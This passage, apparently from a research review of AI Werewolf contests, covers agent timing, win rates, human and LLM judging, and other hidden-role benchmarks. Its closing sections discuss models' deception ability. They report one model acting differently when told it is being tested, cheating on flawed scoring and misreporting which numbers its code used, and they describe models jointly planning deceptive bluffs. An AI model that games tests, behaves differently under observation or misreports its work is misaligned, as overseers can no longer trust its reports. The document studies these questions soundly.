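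On Day 0, only the first three criteria apply. The model weighs the strongest reasons for and against speaking and gives one overall score instead of scoring each criterion separately. Liu and colleagues' list also had a criterion for balance, under which people held back to let quieter members talk. The Werewolf version keeps little of this beyond a warning against speaking too much.

Finally, the model judges whose turn it is, and the program applies a different rule in each case.

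| Whose turn it is | When the agent speaks |
|---|---|
| Its own, because someone has addressed it | Always, using its highest-rated thought |
| Nobody's in particular | If its best deliberate thought scores at least 4.0 |
| Another player's | If its best deliberate thought scores at least 4.3 |

If no deliberate thought scores high enough, the agent sometimes uses the quick one, which keeps it from being silent for too long.

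Every agent always saves the last of its four daily utterances to announce its vote, and the seer always uses its first to report a result. That leaves the seer two utterances for its own thoughts and each of the other players three. The six criteria don't include how many utterances are left, so an agent that rates its thoughts generously could use up these utterances early.

### George under accusation

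In the game with two seers, for example, the werewolf George faced Shion and Mio at the start of Day 2, still under accusation from Mei. After ten seconds of silence, his agent began to think. Its quick thought was that the discussion had stalled. Its best deliberate thought, rated 4.4, was to ask Mio to explain again why she believed Mei. That rating was above both thresholds, so George would have spoken even if it had been someone else's turn.

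Shion had asked George 0.2 seconds earlier why he thought Mei was a fake and whom he would vote for. George's agent had written its line without seeing the question, but to anyone reading the chat, George seemed to ignore Shion and pressure Mio instead.

Mio then asked George why he thought Mei's result was false and how he viewed Shion. Because she had addressed him, he had to reply. His agent chose a thought rated 4.2 and questioned whether Mei's result had a strong enough basis. If Mio had asked Shion instead, the same thought would have fallen short of 4.3, and George would probably have kept quiet. His reply left out his view of Shion, so Mio had to ask again.

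### What ten raters thought

To test the method, Tanaka and colleagues generated 60 self-play games in Japanese, all in the 5-player village. The agents used Adversarial Inner Thoughts in half the games and a baseline in the other half. The baseline judged whose turn it was but did not generate or rate thoughts. A baseline agent always spoke when addressed, stayed silent when another player was addressed, and otherwise spoke with a probability of 30%.

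Ten people recruited online each watched six games, three of each kind, as an animated chat that reproduced the timing. They rated the dialogue from 1 to 7 on six scales.

| Scale | Adversarial Inner Thoughts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to human conversation | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Coherence | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Engagement | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Appropriate timing of speech and silence | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Initiative | 4.9 | 4.6 |
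| Adaptability | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The new method had the higher mean on every scale, but no difference was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was .121, for engagement). The six results are also not independent, because the same people rated the same games on every scale. Timing, the quality the method was meant to improve, had the lowest mean rating in both versions.

When asked which version seemed more natural and human-like, three raters chose the new method, four chose the baseline and three called it a tie. In Liu and colleagues' tests of the original framework, participants preferred it to a different baseline more than 82% of the time. Because the baselines differed, comparing the two results does not prove that the method works worse in Werewolf.

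Even a clear preference would not have shown that better timing was responsible, because the agents with inner thoughts also had several ideas to choose from, and some raters praised their arguments as better supported. *Beyond What to Say* acknowledges that the comparison mixes timing with content and suggests keeping the dialogue fixed while changing only when each line appears, so that raters could judge timing alone. Testing whether timing affects votes would require new games, perhaps with one version of the agents that generates and rates thoughts as before and speaks equally often, but at random moments.

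Timing was also easier for the agents in the test games than it is in the contest. Only games that ended within eight minutes counted, while a single day in the contest allows ten minutes for talk. All five players used the same system, so none had to keep up with a faster opponent.

### The cost of thinking

The raters' most common complaint about the new method was that players left questions unanswered, even when answering could have cleared them of suspicion. The likely cause is delay, since each trigger leads to five requests to the language model, for retrieval, thoughts, ratings, turn-taking and wording, while the baseline makes two. By the time an answer is ready, the conversation may have moved on. Raters complained more often about the baseline's long silences.

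Slow answers matter more in Werewolf than in a friendly chat because other players cannot tell a slow program from an evasive werewolf. *Beyond What to Say* proposes a shorter process for answering direct questions. The agent always speaks when someone addresses it, so the ratings then only determine which thought it uses. It could skip the ratings and reply with its first deliberate thought, but it might reveal a secret that the check for leaks would have caught.

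## How agents are scored and what the scores show

The organisers of the natural-language division count how often each agent wins. They also have people and language models read the game logs and rank the players. No team led on both measures in 2025.

*Beyond What to Say* describes the same two measures for 2026. That year's matches should have finished in August, but the organisers do not seem to have published an overview of the results by early December, so the 2025 contest is the latest with full figures.

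### Six criteria

The readers rank players on five criteria, and on a sixth in villages with more than one werewolf.

| Criterion | What the readers judge |
|---|---|
| A. Wording | Whether the agent's sentences sound natural |
| B. Context | Whether its remarks fit the conversation |
| C. Consistency | Whether it avoids contradicting itself |
| D. Actions | Whether its votes, checks and attacks match what it said |
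| E. Character | Whether it speaks expressively and like the person in its profile |
| F. Teamwork | Whether it cooperates with its side |

Agents could lose marks for good play under criteria C and D, since a werewolf that claims to be a villager contradicts that claim by acting as a werewolf every night. The 2026 rules therefore permit lies and contradictions under these two criteria if they make strategic sense for the agent's role. A possessed player can invent the result of a check without losing marks, but should lose marks if it forgets which result it invented. Anyone applying this rule has to know the players' true roles and guess whether a contradiction was deliberate.

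In 2023, six agents played in Japanese and three teams in English, and people judged the logs. The organisers used to do the judging themselves, giving each team marks from 1 to 5 for the whole contest. For the winter 2024 contest, four paid students instead ranked the players in each game, using logs with team names hidden where necessary. 狩野 and colleagues explain that the marks had been unstable and the judging too much work for the organisers.

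A ranking doesn't depend on how strict a reader is, but it also has no fixed standard. The average rank in a 5-player game is always 3, however well the agents talk, so rankings cannot measure improvement from one year to the next. Win rates cannot either, because the opponents change too. The evidence for progress is mostly the organisers' own impression. In their 2024 overview, Kano and colleagues found the agents much better than in 2023 and credited newer language models, though what agents said still sometimes didn't match what they did.

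sUper_IL had the most wins that September. In the winter contest UEC-IL came first on both measures, with 56.6% of its games won and the best average rank. Its lead in wins over kanolab, at 56.3%, was only 0.3 points.

### Who won in 2025

The main round of 2025 had 120 games in the 5-player village.

| Team | Games | All roles | Werewolf | Possessed | Villager | Seer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
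| CanisLupus | 73 | 67.1% | 75.0% | 42.9% | 66.7% | 81.3% |
| kanolab-nw | 75 | 62.7% | 40.0% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| sunamelli | 75 | 60.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 67.7% | 66.7% |
| CamelliaDragons | 75 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 37.5% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| GPTaku | 77 | 46.8% | 31.3% | 33.3% | 53.3% | 62.5% |
| yharada | 74 | 45.9% | 28.6% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| mille | 77 | 44.2% | 31.3% | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
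| Character-Lab | 74 | 35.1% | 21.4% | 21.4% | 41.9% | 46.7% |
| All teams | 600 | 51.8% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 59.2% | 59.2% |

The last row counts each game five times, once for every player. The "all roles" column is wins divided by games, a micro average. Kano and colleagues print these figures under "Macro" and put the plain average of the four role rates, a macro average, under "Micro". The two labels appear to be swapped, as they do in the winter 2024 report. The choice of measure matters most for mille, which has 44.2% on one and 40.5% on the other. A third column is supposed to count the villager rate twice, but its figures do not follow from the role rates.

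Every game has one werewolf, so the werewolf column also gives the result for the whole werewolf side. That side won 49 of the 120 games, or 40.8% (95% confidence interval about 32% to 50%). It would have won 53.3% if the villages had executed players at random, and a gap of that size is unlikely to be luck. The village side won 59.2%, which is between the 46.7% expected from random execution and the 75% expected with a seer whom everyone believes. Either the discussion helped the villages, or the werewolf side played badly, or both.

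The werewolf side has done a little worse at each recent contest. It won 64 of 122 games in September 2024 (52.5%), 97 of 210 that winter (46.2%) and 40.8% in 2025. Agents may be improving faster at finding werewolves than at playing them. However, the entrants and languages changed between contests, and even the drop from 52.5% to 40.8% is not quite large enough to rule out chance.

CanisLupus was the exception. It won 12 of its 16 games as the werewolf, while the other seven teams together won 37 of 104 (35.6%). Some of that gap will be luck, because CanisLupus is the best of eight teams, but probably not all of it. If it had won as the werewolf only as often as the others, its overall win rate would have been about 58%, behind both kanolab-nw and sunamelli. Pronto's lead in the 2023 protocol final also depended heavily on its results as the werewolf.

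### How far to trust the order

CanisLupus won 49 of 73 games, which is consistent with a true win rate from roughly 56% to 78%. The win rates of the next two teams are well inside that range. Even the 14-point gap between CanisLupus and fourth-place CamelliaDragons could be luck. The results do support the conclusion that the top three teams were stronger than Character-Lab. Most of the figures for single roles are based on 14 to 16 games, too few to compare teams.

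The line-ups add to the uncertainty because agents win or lose with their teammates. A villager's record therefore depends on which agent was the seer and how well the werewolf lied. A fair schedule would put every team in every role with every combination of opponents. Eight teams can fill five seats in 56 ways, and the server can deal the roles to each group in 60 ways, which makes 3,360 different games. The organisers had time for 120 and acknowledge that this limits the reliability of the win rates. Differences in the mix of roles matter less, because they changed a team's expected win rate by less than one percentage point.

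Each team would need to play about 1,500 games, twenty times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between win rates of 60% and 65%. Protocol agents can easily play that many, but agents that wait for a language model before every remark cannot do so in the few days the organisers allow for a round.

For 2026, AIWolfDial kept the option of counting only matches among the top teams. This would remove weak opponents from the comparison but leave little data. In a contest the size of 2025's, about two of the 120 games would have included only the best five teams.

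### Good talkers and good players

Four people ranked the players in ten of the 120 games. Each team appeared in only six or seven of those ten. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

| Team | Wording | Context | Consistency | Actions | Character | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunamelli | 2.16 | **2.08** | **2.00** | **2.25** | 2.54 | 60.0% |
| yharada | **2.12** | 2.25 | 2.37 | 3.33 | 2.58 | 45.9% |
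| CanisLupus | 3.00 | 2.87 | 2.95 | 2.41 | **2.37** | 67.1% |
| kanolab-nw | 3.12 | 2.75 | 2.87 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 62.7% |
| GPTaku | 2.53 | 2.89 | 3.07 | 2.57 | 3.17 | 46.8% |
| CamelliaDragons | 3.12 | 3.08 | 2.87 | 3.04 | 3.12 | 53.3% |
| Character-Lab | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.08 | 35.1% |
| mille | 4.14 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.35 | 4.32 | 44.2% |

People ranked sunamelli best on three of the five criteria, though it came third in wins. CanisLupus won most often but led only on character, and was in the middle of the table for wording and consistency. Mille, the rule-based agent from 2017, misread much of the conversation, spoke in stock sentences and came last on all five criteria. Yet it won 44.2% of its games, against 35.1% for Character-Lab, which used GPT-5 mini. That nine-point difference could easily be luck, but there is no clear sign that mille lost more often than the agent built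 on a recent language model. Kano and his co-organisers have long argued that vague or contradictory players lose at Werewolf, and mille's results don't fit that argument well.

Some criteria track winning more closely than others. The three best teams on criterion D, whether actions match words, also won most often, and the rank correlation across all eight teams was 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). For wording it was only 0.34. This makes sense because an agent whose votes follow from its arguments is presumably using the conversation to decide, while natural phrasing doesn't change any player's role. Yharada had the most natural wording but the second-worst score for actions, and it won less than half its games. With only eight teams and five criteria, however, one high correlation may be due to chance. In the winter 2024 contest, 狩野 and colleagues had noticed that the top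 two teams in wins were also the top two for consistency and context, but this did not happen again in 2025.

The rankings have a possible conflict of interest. Kano and colleagues thank members of Kano's laboratory for evaluating the logs, and the same laboratory had entered kanolab-nw and yharada. The results show no obvious favouritism, and GPT-5 rated yharada's wording in the same games even more highly than the human evaluators did.

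### Language models as judges

In 2025 the organisers added two LLM judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5. They ran each judge on the ten games that people had read, and then on every available log.

The judge receives two messages. The first explains the format of the log, which lists every remark, whisper, vote, check and execution in order. The second contains the players' profiles, the criterion, the log and an instruction to rank the players without ties. The log includes each player's true role and team name, and ends with the winner. A judge needs the roles to recognise a deliberate lie, but knowing who won could make the winners' play look better than it was.

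Kano and colleagues conclude that the judges' rankings correlate well with people's, although the order sometimes changes. The correlation is high partly because mille was clearly the weakest speaker. The next table gives the correlation between the judges' and people's average ranks for the same ten games, with and without mille.

| Criterion | GPT-4o, eight teams | GPT-4o, without mille | GPT-5, eight teams | GPT-5, without mille |
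|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wording | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| B. Context | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| C. Consistency | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| D. Actions | 0.50 | −0.21 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| E. Character | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Among the seven teams that used language models, GPT-4o's rankings for consistency and actions were almost unrelated to people's. For example, it ranked Character-Lab first for consistency, while people ranked it seventh. GPT-5's rankings were closer to people's. To assess consistency or actions, a judge must remember what a player said and compare it with something the player said or did later, whereas wording can be judged from a single line. Kano and colleagues give only averages for the four readers, so it is unclear how well the readers agreed with one another, and if they often disagreed, no judge could match them closely.

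GPT-5 and people disagreed most about GPTaku. GPT-5 gave it an average rank of 4.57 for consistency, worse than mille, while people gave it 3.07. GPTaku's villagers were built to falsely claim to be the seer and sometimes retract the claim. The 2025 judging instructions included the criterion about contradictions but no exception for strategic lies, so GPT-5 may have marked GPTaku down for playing as its designers intended. Nobody has checked this, but the organisers could do so by having GPT-5 judge the same logs again with the 2026 wording.

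A judge may also favour text from its own family of models, but the evidence is mixed. In the 13-player games, the judge, GPT-4o, ranked the wording of kanolab-nw, which runs on GPT-4o, higher than people did. But it put CamelliaDragons, which also runs on GPT-4o, at or near the bottom.

The judges are perhaps most useful for showing how unreliable rankings from ten games can be. In the ten-game sample, GPT-5 ranked sunamelli first on every criterion except wording. Across all the logs, it still ranked sunamelli first for consistency and actions, but second for context and third for character, where sunamelli's average rank fell from 1.50 to 2.57. Only the number of games had changed, so people's rankings, which come from the same ten games, could shift just as much.

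### Thirteen players

In the new 13-player village, the agents talked less fluently and paid less attention to context than the organisers, Kano and colleagues, had expected from recent language models. They left questions unanswered, repeated themselves and ignored important statements, including role claims. Ignoring a claim is harmful in this village because the seer, the medium and the bodyguard can share what they know only by announcing it. The werewolves could whisper to each other, but they showed little of the teamwork the organisers had hoped this would bring. These problems were less common in five-player games.

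The organisers suggest two explanations. The teams had little experience of the format and may not have tuned their agents for it. The larger village also has many more relationships to track, and giving a language model the conversation may not be enough. They think agents will at least need better prompts. Both explanations are plausible, and the results are not enough to tell them apart. CamelliaDragons, for instance, was an average talker with five players but came last on every criterion with thirteen. This could be a failure to scale or a fault that one more round of testing would have caught.

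The werewolf side won nine of the 13 games, and random execution would have given it about ten. The apparent reversal of the 5-player result is therefore not evidence that either side played better or worse than chance, and 13 games are too few to tell anyway.

Five of the six teams had two or three copies of their agent in the 13-player village, and all 13 agents played in every game. This setup happens to test the measures, because copies of one program should get about the same score and any difference between them is noise.

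| Agent | Games won by each copy | People's rank for wording | People's rank for teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunamelli | 4, 8, 8 | 4.00, 3.95, 3.85 | 5.00, 4.80, 4.60 |
| CanisLupus | 6, 6 | 6.07, 5.52 | 4.55, 5.20 |
| kanolab-nw | 6, 8, 6 | 6.17, 6.57, 7.27 | 5.20, 7.17, 5.42 |
| Character-Lab | 2, 4 | 7.47, 6.75 | 7.90, 7.00 |
| mille | 2, 6 | 10.45, 10.07 | 10.40, 10.95 |
| CamelliaDragons | 6 | 10.82 | 12.75 |

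Win counts varied widely between copies of the same agent. One copy of sunamelli won four games and another won eight, while only six wins separated the best and worst agents in the field. Every copy was on the werewolf side four times and on the village side nine times, so the gap resulted from which games it happened to be a werewolf in. The rankings were much more consistent. For wording, copies were within about one place of each other, while the agents as a whole were spread over seven places. GPT-5 was similarly consistent, ranking sunamelli's three copies at 3.0, 2.2 and 3.0, whereas GPT-4o ranked them at 8.0, 5.6 and 5.9. GPT-5's rankings also matched people's much more closely here, with a correlation of 0.98 for wording, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4o.

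The teamwork ranks are limited evidence of how well the agents cooperated. One agent has to come first even if none of them cooperate, so CanisLupus's good rank doesn't contradict the organisers' complaint. The ranks people gave for teamwork are also almost identical to the ones they gave for context (correlation 0.98). Readers may have seen so little teamwork that they ranked each player on a general impression instead.

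### Scoring the parts separately

Some researchers have stopped using wins to score small experiments. Ohmizo and Manabe (2026), in *LLMを用いた人狼エージェントにおける動的記憶蓄積による発言の一貫性維持と効率化*, left out win rates because chance strongly affects results in the 5-player village. They compared an agent that rereads the whole conversation before each remark with one that keeps a running summary, in 20 games each. Players on the village side voted for the werewolf 22% of the time with the full conversation and 44% with the summary. Fourteen students rated the summarising agent's speech slightly less natural, at 3.2 out of 5 against 3.6.

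Counting votes gives at least three observations per game instead of one. These observations are not independent, since villagers influence each other, but they reflect the skill being measured more directly than the final result does. But the measure ignores whether an agent can persuade others to vote with it.

*Tendency Profiling* (Harada and Kano, 2026) proposes scoring the language model instead of the finished agent. Its six axes cover how a model takes in a conversation, how it thinks and how it speaks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had different strengths, so an agent might do best with different models for different steps. The profiles could help a team choose its models, but a good profile is not yet evidence that an agent will play well.

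Working out roles and influencing votes are the two skills that win rates mix together most thoroughly. Mikami and Yamato (2026) measured them separately in *A Comparative Analysis of Protocols and Natural Language for Tactical Communication in Werewolf AI*, using remarks from real game logs. Some agents guessed roles accurately but could not influence the others. Others guessed wrong and still led the village to vote as they wanted. The first kind of agent needs better arguments, and a village that follows the second kind needs to become harder to persuade, but a table of wins shows neither problem.

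## Comparison with other tests of language models in hidden-role games

The opponents in AI Wolf change from year to year, so its matches cannot show whether agents are improving. They also cannot show how agents would do against people, because only programs take part. Other experiments have tested both, though with different games and different limits on conversation. Some researchers also hope to use such games to predict how a model will behave in other settings, which is much harder.

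### Newer models at Blood on the Clocktower

Language models performed poorly at first. In 2023, *From Text to Tactic* compared ChatGPT with rule-based bots at Avalon. ChatGPT won 22.2% of its games on the good side against evil bots, while a rule-based bot in the same position won 38.2%.

*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower between recent models. Patel bought about $20,000 of computing credits to run them. The game resembles Werewolf. A good team tries to execute the Demon, who leads an evil team and kills a player each night. Evil players know their teammates. Every player has a role with its own power, so the good team gets more evidence than villagers do in AI Wolf, and some of it can be false even when nobody lies.

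In each game, one model played the whole good team and another played the whole evil team. This avoids a problem in AI Wolf, where an agent's record depends on teammates that other people designed. It also makes the task easier in one respect, because copies of the same model can probably predict each other's plans better than different models can.

Patel ranked the models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. If one model is rated d points above another, it should win this share of their games:

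1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, came first. It was about 430 points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, so it should beat that model 92% of the time. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, was 580 points below Astra, which corresponds to a 97% win rate for Astra.

These percentages are predictions from the ratings, and with 386 games in total, each pair of models played few games against each other. The overall improvement is still hard to doubt, because even if the 430-point gap were off by 100 points in either direction, Astra would be expected to win between 87% and 95% of its games against Opus 4.6.

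### Two joint bluffs

Patel was more impressed by individual plays than by the ratings. In one game, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be. One of its allies, the Baron, whose power did not depend on staying alive, whispered that he was expendable and that the Demon should accuse him. The good team, played by Claude Opus 5.5, executed him. Then the Undertaker, who learns the roles of executed players much as AI Wolf's medium does, truthfully announced that he had been the Baron. The village concluded that the Demon really was the Investigator and trusted it until the evil team won.

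The Undertaker's report confirmed the accusation, but it did not justify that trust, because a Demon knows its own team and can make a true accusation. In effect, the village followed a rule of completely trusting one kind of claim, and Wang had proved that no such rule is safe for villagers in Werewolf.

In the other game, Opus 5.5 was evil and Opus 4.6 was good. The good team had a Saint, whose execution would lose it the game immediately, and it had correctly identified the Demon. But another evil player could become the new Demon if he died. She joined the accusations against him and proposed that if the game continued after his execution, the village should execute the Saint next, since the Saint must have been lying. The Saint, confident that the game would end, called this a fair deal. The Demon used his last words to urge the village to keep to it.

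Two werewolves in a 9- or 13-player village could try something like the first bluff. One would pose as the seer and accuse the other, and the medium would confirm the accusation after the execution. This can't work in the 5-player village, because executing its only werewolf ends the game. AI Wolf's organisers saw little teamwork of any kind in the 13-player games of 2025.

These are highlights, so they don't show how often the models play this well. The play is still far better than in the 2024 self-play game in which Qi and Inaba's werewolf demanded the execution of its only ally three times and lost. Patel finds the newer models more coherent over a long game, but he also sees limits in the models' long-term strategy and reasoning.

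### Better at catching liars

The improvement may differ between the two sides. According to Blanco, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in the Clocktower games comes from its models' play on the good team, where they rely less on isolated evidence. On the evil team, the two companies' models perform almost equally well.

*carrot parsnip a social deduction game for llm evals*, a small test posted on the forum LessWrong, found a similar pattern. Its five-player game has one hidden "Parsnip" among the "Carrots", and each of five models played 50 games in each role. As a Carrot, Grok 4.1 Fast won 78% of games, while the other four models won 22% to 32%. As the Parsnip, it won 64%, and the others won 50% to 76%. These figures follow the post's written discussion because the headings in its results table appear to be swapped. The post concludes that Grok is better at detecting deception than at deceiving,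 at least in this game.

The second result could simply reflect weak opponents. A liar's win rate depends on how well its opponents detect lies, and weak opponents miss good and bad liars alike.

### Werewolf leaderboards

Foaster, a French start-up, tested seven models at Werewolf itself. Each pair played ten games, which gives the total of 210 that The Decoder reports. The village has six players: two werewolves, a seer, two ordinary villagers and a witch, who has one potion to save a victim and one to kill. There is no possessed role. The players elect a mayor, who breaks tied votes, and an executed player's role becomes public.

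Each day has three rounds of discussion, and a player may speak once in each. Players who want to defend themselves go first. AI Wolf's speaking order is random, so an accused agent may have to wait while the other agents add accusations.

GPT-5 finished clearly first and GPT-OSS last, but the order in between is less certain. Each model played ten games against each of six opponents, about 30 of them as the werewolves. In Foaster's ratings for that side, Kimi K2 scored 1168 and Grok 4 scored 1134, a gap that would give Kimi only about 55 wins in 100. Thirty games are too few to detect such a difference. Foaster's descriptions of the models' personalities are also uncertain, because each rests on a few striking games.

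In one of those games, a seer exposed Grok 4 as a werewolf, and Grok replied that it was the real seer and had found its accuser to be a werewolf. Its partner backed the story, and the last villager joined them in voting out the seer. In 2024, Sato and colleagues had written a special rule for this situation because the GPT model they used would only deny the charge. Grok's opponent in that game was GPT-OSS, the weakest model in the table. In another game, a village of Qwen3 models noticed that Grok's two werewolves always defended each other, and eliminated both.

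Foaster's games used models from 2025. Kaggle Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind launched with Kaggle, has a newer leaderboard. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf in January 2026. Kelly credits them with noticing when a player's votes do not match its public claims, which is close to AIWolfDial's criterion D. Google DeepMind makes both models, so it has an interest in the result, although Kelly calls the platform independent.

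The leaderboard uses an "equilibrium rating" instead of Elo. Such ratings come from game theory and are meant to keep scores from shifting when someone enters several near-copies of one model. They would also suit AI Wolf's 13-player village, which had two or three copies of most agents.

Clocktower Radio, another 2026 leaderboard, has two models play mirrored eight-player games and publishes separate win rates for good and evil. Mirroring balances any advantage the rules give one side. Dead players can keep talking, according to the site's *How It Works*, so killing a well-informed player does not silence it as it would in AI Wolf.

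The rules for discussion can change the result of a comparison. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes experiments by Huang and Xiao in which language models played Mafia. When all the agents spoke at the same time, they identified hidden enemies better than silent agents did in each of nine set-ups, which had 8 to 46 players. Taking turns removed most of that benefit. With 70 players, agents that read eight statements a day did worse than agents that read none.

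AI Wolf's Turn-Based Track uses the format that helped less. Its villages have far fewer than 70 players, but the finding still suggests that the format, and not only the models, may be responsible when discussion fails to expose a werewolf. It also means that a model's rank in one game may not hold in a game with a different discussion format.

### Deep Wolf against people

The test with human players that most resembles AI Wolf is also one of the oldest. Deep Wolf, a 2023 agent, played the 5-player village with four people, under rules largely taken from the natural-language division. It could only choose from about 100 sentences per role that people had used in earlier games, and it picked the one its network rated most likely to lead to a win. *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* reports Deep Wolf's win rates.

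| Role | Deep Wolf | People in games with Deep Wolf | People in games without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 29% | 52% | 41% |
| Seer | 25% | 60% | 62% |
| Possessed | 44% | 45% | 40% |
| Villager | 56% | 55% | 60% |

Deep Wolf did about as well as people when it played a villager or the possessed, but much worse in the two most important roles, the seer and the werewolf. As the werewolf it won 29% of its games, while people won 52%. The real gap is probably smaller, because the human werewolves often played against Deep Wolf, which was a poor seer. In games between people only, werewolves won 41%. The developers don't report how many games Deep Wolf played, so the 29% could come from as few as seven.

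The paper includes one game that Deep Wolf won as the werewolf. On Day 1, Deep Wolf twice proposed the same odd plan, naming a different player each time. On Day 2, the seer announced that Deep Wolf was the werewolf, but Deep Wolf had already finished talking for the day. The human playing the possessed then declared "I am a traitor" and proposed a "power play". Deep Wolf only had to follow this tactic when voting, and the two voted the seer out.

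In the 48 human games without Deep Wolf, the werewolf won 41% of the time, almost the same as the 40.8% in AIWolfDial's 120 games of 2025. Language models therefore produce about the same balance between the sides as people do in a very similar village. They could still be weaker players than people, since both sides could be equally weak. With only 48 human games, the werewolf's true win rate against people could also be 14 points higher or lower.

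### An agent trained by reinforcement learning

In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to correct language models' tendency to favor certain actions when they should choose at random. They asked GPT-4 to play rock-paper-scissors 100 times. It correctly reasoned every time that it should choose at random, but it still chose rock too often. In Werewolf, a model without further training tended to kill Player 0 on the first night, so a bodyguard could beat it by always protecting Player 0.

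In their agent, a language model first guesses each player's role and rates the player's reliability from 1 to 10. It then proposes several different actions or speeches, and a second, small network picks one. This network was trained by reinforcement learning, which means it played many games and became more likely to make choices that led to wins. It played against current and earlier versions of itself and language-model agents with fixed styles of play, and never trained with people.

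The village had seven players: two werewolves, a seer, a bodyguard and three villagers. Each player spoke once a day, so an agent could not answer a reply to its own speech until the next day. Xu and colleagues recruited 160 people, who each played ten games in a row and knew which players were programs. The next table shows how often the seventh player won in games with six people.

| Seventh player | On the village side | As a werewolf | Average of the two |
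|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without the trained network | 29% | 54% | 42% |
| Full agent | 36% | 67% | 52% |
| Person | 38% | 66% | 52% |

On average, the full agent did as well as a person, which Xu and colleagues call human-level play. But their reported margins of error are between five and eight points, so these games alone do not firmly establish the agent's ten-point lead over the version that chose without training. A similar lead, 50% against 42%, appeared when each agent played with six copies of the full agent.

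These rules heavily favour werewolves, so the 67% is not evidence of exceptional lying. The werewolves first attack before the first vote. If the bodyguard saved nobody and the village executed players at random, it would have to pick a werewolf from six players and then the other from four, which happens in one game in twelve. The average also gives both sides equal weight, although a player is a werewolf in only two games in seven.

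Both studies used models that are now outdated. Deep Wolf's network had about 140 million parameters, and Xu and colleagues' agent relied on models from before 2025. In 2025, Eckhaus and colleagues put an agent that used a small model into an online chat, where it won about as often as the humans it played with. Rahimirad and colleagues' agent beat people at Avalon the same year. None of these four trials used a model like GPT-6 Astra. Its lead over other models at Clocktower suggests that it would do well against people, but people may be harder or easier to fool than other models.

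### A capability that could be used elsewhere

Kelly argues that Werewolf is a safe place to test a model's ability to deceive, because nothing in the real world depends on the outcome. On this view, the lies matter only for the skill they show. The Baron's sacrifice is good evidence of that skill. The evil players had to predict what the Undertaker would report and how the village would interpret it, then secretly agree to give up one of their own. Little of this planning is specific to Clocktower, and Astra is a general-purpose model, so it could in principle plan the same way with other agents at work.

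How much of the skill would carry over outside the game is uncertain. Players know that there are liars among them, and usually how many. They have fixed roles and must make a decision every day. Xu and colleagues say that their agent cannot be applied directly outside text-based Werewolf. In ordinary work, a deceptive agent would face people who are less suspicious but can check its claims against files, logs and other records.

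A high win rate may not reflect deception, because the werewolf side can also win when the villagers reason badly, as several games in AI Wolf show. Mirakhor (2026) built a benchmark called AmongUs-X to address this problem, with more than 8,700 games of Among Us and 21 families of models. The agents report what they believe at fixed points during each meeting, so an observer can check whether a liar's speech changed anyone's mind.

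*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) similarly separates two abilities in One Night Werewolf, classic Werewolf and Avalon. Some of its tasks test whether an agent can infer hidden roles, and others test whether its messages change the group's votes. Such measures make the argument from capability much stronger than a leaderboard does, because they isolate the ability that might be dangerous outside the game.

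### What permission to lie leaves out

Hidden-role games provide very little evidence about whether a model is inclined to deceive, as opposed to able to. Rahimirad and colleagues' Avalon experiments prompt the evil player to "pretend to be a good player" and to create confusion through "subtle misdirections". A model that does so is following instructions, and one that refused would play badly without necessarily being more honest as an assistant.

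The other players have also agreed to the deception. In the consent form for their trial, Xu and colleagues warned people that the game involved deception and that the AI agents might lie, so nobody there had the usual expectation that a model would tell the truth.

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) presents a hidden-role simulation as a way to study when and why models deceive. The game is well suited to studying how they deceive and how trust forms among the other players. But the designer assigns the traitors to mislead the others from the start, which largely determines when and why they deceive.

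One reply is that a game could reveal a player's preference between honesty and deception, at least within the game, if the player could win equally well with either and its prompt recommended neither. AI Wolf doesn't give werewolves this choice, because they can hardly win by telling the truth. Villagers come closer to having it, since they can help their side by lying or by telling the truth, but GPTaku's villagers lied only when Okada and Ito's rules told them to.

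Another reply is that a model rewarded for successful lies in thousands of training games might become readier to lie elsewhere, even if each lie was within the rules. This is a reasonable worry about reinforcement learning on Werewolf. Researchers could test it by measuring the same model's honesty on ordinary tasks before and after the training, but a contest between finished agents cannot settle it.

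Tests outside games have found language models being dishonest without permission. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that offered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an obvious shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also misreported which numbers its code had used.

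The post describes these results as tentative, and they come from a few days' work. If they hold up, they weaken any inference from a model's behaviour in a game to its honesty elsewhere. A model that changes its behaviour when it recognises a test will easily recognise Werewolf, so neither its lies as a werewolf nor its candour as a villager would show whether it is honest with users. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, where it had not been assigned a role.
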